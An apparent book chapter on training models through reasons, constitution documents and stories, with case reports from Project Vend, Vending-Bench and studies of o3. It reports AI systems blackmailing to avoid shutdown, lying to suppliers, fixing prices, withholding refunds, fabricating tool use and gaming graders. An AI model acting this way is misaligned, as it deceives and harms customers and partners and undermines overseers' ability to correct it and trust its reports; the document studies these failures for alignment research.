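This moves the model from advising others to acting itself. The rule "don't deceive the people who are relying on you" applies to a user tempted to backdate an invoice, to Claude and to a receptionist, whereas "don't threaten Kyle" wouldn't help that user. Anyone who can explain to a guest why they shouldn't lie on an insurance claim also knows why they shouldn't falsify the hotel's records. They may not act on that reason, but in this experiment the model mostly did.

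The model trained on the advice also did better than the others outside the three scenarios, on an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not on such broader measures. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios of this kind. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such scenarios.

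### Whether the reasons did the work

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone are often not enough, and that a model has to learn why good behaviour makes sense. Their results support the claim about demonstrations better than the claim about reasons, because the two sets of scenario answers differed in more than the reasons they gave. In one published example from the better set, the assistant has a chance to falsify performance records. It declines, and also plans to document the situation, object to an unfair measure and go through the proper channels. The answer shows different behaviour as well as a fuller explanation, so the model may have benefited from seeing a legitimate alternative.

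The advice data raise a similar doubt. Claude first drafted each answer under an instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. It then rewrote the draft with the relevant part of the constitution in view. A model trained on the first drafts misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than one with no extra training. Those drafts presumably also included reasons for their advice, so including reasons isn't enough by itself. The quality of the reasons, or how closely they fit the constitution, seems to matter a great deal.

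A cleaner comparison would keep the actions the same and change only the explanation. Suppose two trainee receptionists see the same 600 guests sign the register. One reads in a handbook that guests sign so that the fire brigade will know who is in the building, and the other reads that they sign so that the accountant will know whom to bill. The trainees will behave identically until a guest's sister stays the night for free on the sofa, when only a trainee who uses the first reason will ask her to sign.

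### Handbooks and stories

The team also trained models on text about Claude, much as in the Pangolin experiment. Some documents explained the constitution, and others were openly fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well. Training on a large collection of both worked best, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail and the constitution doesn't directly discuss such scenarios.

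Kutasov and colleagues think stories help because a narrator can show how a character reaches a decision, as well as what it does. Many of their stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism. But they didn't establish that describing the characters' inner lives made a difference. Any large set of stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well.

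They also offer an explanation for why Claude misbehaved. Its earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which didn't cover an agent acting on its own with access to a company's email. The model may have treated the scenario as the opening of a thriller and continued with what an AI in a thriller would do, much as Dave Eshelman copied a prison officer from a film. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude. The name seems to have brought out some of the effect of the safety training, but the rate was still quite high for Claude.

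The same information worked less well as chat. The researchers turned each document into a user's question and an assistant's answer, and trained separate models on these chats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and hallucinated less about it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns most of what it learns about the world from documents in pre-training, so it readily learns new facts in that form. It might learn from a chat only that the assistant tends to say such things when asked.

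The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, which the pre-training experiment had left out. Small Claude models that had read about the constitution were still ahead after further training on harmful requests, and kept improving. But that training rewarded good behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The model that had learned to write German reviews as Pangolin suggests that the result could be different when the reward conflicts with the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

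### OpenAI's values and the trouble with easy examples

OpenAI has also started to put more weight on reasons. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Similarly, a receptionist who knows what the job is for should be able to manage when the computer breaks.

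There is no evidence yet on how well it works. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach the values and will share results later. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The new version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". If OpenAI trains its models on the text, this change could help them recognise that it describes them, though OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason.

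Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases. This is a practical version of the problem with the 600 ordinary arrivals. Suppose a hotel's handbook describes a man who asks for a woman's room number and mentions that he plans to rob her. Privacy, safety, the law and the hotel's reputation all require the receptionist to refuse, so the example doesn't show which of them matters most. If the man is instead her husband and says she has a heart condition and isn't answering her phone, respect for her privacy conflicts with concern for her safety. A trainee learns much more about the hotel's priorities from the right answer in this second case.

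The advice that worked so well on Claude was about ethically ambiguous situations, which may partly explain why so little of it was enough.

### Reciting the reasons without acting on them

A model could learn to produce excellent explanations and still behave badly, and models can mention an ethical concern without acting on it. In one of the blackmail tests, a model wrote that using Kyle's affair as leverage might count as blackmail, called it a grey area, and did it anyway because being wiped would stop it from serving American interests. After training on the advice data, the model considered five options in a similar scenario and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. In both cases the explanation matched the behaviour, but someone who read only the remark about blackmail would have predicted the wrong action.

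To test whether models were merely reciting the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues compared models that had read different amounts and mixtures of text about it. The models that remembered it better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. The constitution doesn't describe the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have passed that test by reciting a passage. This is fairly good evidence that the reading changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that they used the reasons they remembered, because a larger or better set of documents could have improved memory and behaviour separately. Recall of the constitution can also improve without better answers to the open questions, as happened with reinforcement learning.

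An earlier Anthropic study, *Believe It or Not*, tested whether training a model on synthetic documents makes it believe their claims. The training sometimes produced genuine beliefs and sometimes didn't.

Models that had read the documents gave different answers when researchers asked "what does Claude think" and then "what do you think", as though they had learned much about Claude without fully seeing themselves as Claude. Adding conversations in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution didn't close this gap, which remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

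## What systems at work have shown

Claude blackmailed Kyle at a fictional company, but language models also do real jobs, where customers make requests that no researcher planned. In early 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and described what happened in *Project Vend*. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

Nobody had trained the model, nicknamed Claudius, to run a shop. It knew the role from human text and a short set of instructions. According to the part Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, its task was "to generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. For physical work such as restocking, it could email Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the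 trial with Anthropic.

### Delivery in person

On 31 March 2025 Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. After noticing that it was April Fool's Day, it made up a meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. It then went back to running the shop.

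Here, copying how a human shopkeeper behaves interfered with the purpose of the role. A customer who has ordered a drink needs someone to bring it, and Claudius could have arranged that by emailing Andon Labs. Instead, it promised to bring the drink itself, as a human shopkeeper would have done.

Marks and colleagues explain Claudius's claim about wearing a blazer by the characters a model learns from text. Many of them are human, so the model sometimes simulates the Assistant as a human too. This is plausible, but Claudius had the same training on every other day and made no such claim. The self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues analysed may have played a part. Once Claudius had written about visiting Evergreen Terrace, a shopkeeper with a body fitted the conversation better than one without. Parts of the setup were also misleading. For example, Claudius was told it was using email when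 it was using the chat program Slack. Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode.

### Generous at the shop's expense

Claudius also lost money. Customers talked it into discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A discount that size loses money on any item marked up by less than a third. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

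Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, this is goal carry-over in a real job, because the assistant's goal of pleasing people persisted in a role that was supposed to make money.

Some of the mistakes don't fit this explanation. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Ordering the cans would have pleased the customer and made $85. Claudius's biggest loss came from metal cubes that it priced without doing any research and sold for less than it had paid. It could have done this because it didn't know what the cubes had cost, rather than out of generosity. It may even have brought back the discount codes out of forgetfulness, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once and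 it had to rely on notes.

### Which changes helped

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went much better. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with new instructions and better tools. It could always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before placing an order. Losing weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

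One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. This routine helped where a general instruction to make profits had not, probably because it gave the model information it would otherwise have guessed.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, to pressure it to perform. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Some of the increase may only reflect a growing business, but an agent that wanted to please customers would also replace one kind of generosity with others. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so in effect one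 assistant was supervising another, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Claudius was still easy to fool. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", then asked to change it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir, a member of staff, was the new chief executive. Anthropic compares the way the models made business decisions to the way a friend who wants to be nice would make them.

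Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in overlapping stages, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it is hard to say how much any one change contributed. Many of the customers were also trying to make Claudius misbehave, so we can't use the number of giveaways to estimate how often it would give things away in a railway station. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines run by AI agents, but those were also in the offices of AI companies and similar firms.

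### Profit without a shopkeeper's limits

In Andon Labs' simulated version of the business, Vending-Bench, later Claude models had nearly the opposite problem. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the bank balance. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

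Opus 4.6 lied to a supplier to get a better deal, writing that other distributors were offering chips for $0.50 to $0.80 a unit. Inc. reports that, according to Andon Labs, the model had made these quotes up. It also kept a $3.50 refund that it owed a customer. In a version with competing businesses, it organised a cartel to fix prices.

For a learner whose reward is the bank balance, a $3.50 refund is a loss unless it brings the customer back, whereas a decent shopkeeper pays it because the customer is owed the money. Owners want profit too, but they rarely write "don't cheat anyone" into a job description because they expect people to know it. Claude had certainly read about honest shopkeepers, but that didn't stop it from lying when told to maximise a number.

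We can't conclude that Claude went from too kind to too ruthless in a year. Claudius was an older model, dealt with real people who wanted favours, and had milder instructions. According to Manthorpe, Opus 4.6 also worked out that it was in a simulation. A model might treat a simulated business as a game in which lying is allowed, just as people who are usually honest at work bluff at cards. The email to the supplier could have come from a model without scruples or from one that believed nobody would be harmed.

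Good behaviour in the simulation is just as ambiguous. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' report on a model from May 2026, describes the model as better behaved but less profitable. The model rejected a plan to raise prices together with a competitor, writing that this was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also refused to collude, but wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An observer who saw only the prices couldn't tell the two refusals apart. If their written reasons were their real ones, the two models would behave differently from each other once collusion was safe.

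The improvement didn't last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026), Claude Fable 5 again lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor. It was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme when it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, while inventing suppliers' bids, breaking agreements and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the test doesn't prove the model would do the same in a live business.

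### Counting the lies

Striking emails from a few runs don't show how common such behaviour is. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,583 emails that competing agents sent each other in 20 simulated years. The agents ran on 13 models and were instructed to run a profitable business. The researchers found nothing in the instructions for or against deception or collusion.

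An AI judge first sorted the emails into categories. A program then compared the factual claims in each email with the simulator's own log, and another AI judge read the sender's reasoning for signs of intent. These checks flagged 12.6% of the emails as containing a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. False claims were the most common. Every run included such emails, though about a quarter of the individual agents sent none.

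In one of them, Opus 4.6 told Gemini 3 Pro that a few operators were already discussing prices. It proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. Li and colleagues count such a proposal whether or not anyone then raises a price, so their figure measures what agents write, not how much damage they do.

The study also gives some hints about causes. An agent that had received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of replying with one, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. Running low on stock had a similar effect. Models that made more money weren't more likely to write such emails. Li and colleagues present these only as correlations. But the behaviour varied with the agent's circumstances, which a fixed "ruthless trader" character wouldn't explain very well.

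Few real shops could supply the same evidence. The researchers had every email, each day's true stock and prices, and the reasoning behind each message. A hotel that used an AI receptionist would have the transcripts, but often no record of whether a room was empty when the receptionist said it was fully booked.

### The laptop that o3 didn't have

Like Claudius, OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have a human's equipment. In a 2025 study at the research lab Transluce, Chowdhury and colleagues found that o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, outside the chat. Marks and colleagues recount that it also claimed to have made mistakes while using the laptop, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line of the screen.

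Marks and colleagues explain this the same way they explain the blazer. Programmers write about running code on their laptops, and a model that has learned from their writing describes itself as they would describe themselves.

Others suspect that the training reward is the cause. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* suggests that training may have rewarded o3 for successful tool use and sometimes counted faked use as real. Halstead and Westover make a related argument about the smaller o3-mini. A grader who can't see the model's reasoning may prefer an answer that claims to have done the work to one that admits it hasn't. If an admission scores 0 and a successful bluff scores 1, bluffing gives a higher average score however rarely it succeeds, unless the grader deducts points for failed bluffs.

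Experimental evidence suggests that training made o3 sensitive to graders' preferences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither copy could satisfy both groups, so comparing the two showed whose preference had more influence. Later versions favored the graders' preferred style more than earlier versions did.

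The researchers repeated this with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had read that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing tasks. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports that in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

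This makes the reward explanation more credible, but Højmark and colleagues didn't test claims about laptops. They also used versions from a training run without safety training, which may have behaved differently from the o3 that OpenAI released. Reward also doesn't easily explain the MacBook claim, since "I ran the code" would have sounded just as confident and been easier to believe.

The two explanations probably work together. Reward could have taught o3 to claim that it had checked its answer, and human text could have supplied the details of how a programmer checks. Researchers could use the method with two copies to help separate these explanations, teaching one copy that graders reward a model for admitting it hasn't run any code and teaching the other the opposite. If only the second copy kept mentioning its laptop, that would be strong evidence for the reward explanation.

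### Recording people at work

Claudius and o3 learned about jobs mostly from what people had written. Some developers now record people as they work, which is much closer to watching the receptionist for a month. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta would install software called the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' computers. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) reports that the software records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work apps and websites, and takes periodic screenshots for context. Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson said the company wouldn't use the data to assess performance. This may also matter for the training, since people who think their employer is grading them might use their computers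 differently.

In LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a Meta spokesperson explains that agents need real examples of how people use computers, such as moving the mouse, clicking buttons and choosing from dropdown menus. These actions don't show why someone is doing the work. Some reasons will still end up in the recordings, because employees type messages to each other and a screenshot may catch a customer's email. At a hotel desk, the recording would include a note about a guest's lost luggage if the receptionist had it on the screen. But if a colleague mentioned a burst pipe aloud, the recording would show the receptionist moving a guest out of room 214 without showing the reason.

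An agent trained on these recordings could become very good at using dropdown menus without learning why anyone picked a particular option. Meta could ask employees to occasionally add a sentence explaining their choices, but this would interrupt their work, and people don't always know why they do things.

Meta's longer-term plan might produce better evidence. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo by Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. When a reviewer stops an agent from sending a guest to the flooded room, the correction contains information that years of recorded clicks might not, because no employee would have made that mistake. The correction would be more useful if the reviewer also wrote down what was wrong with the room.
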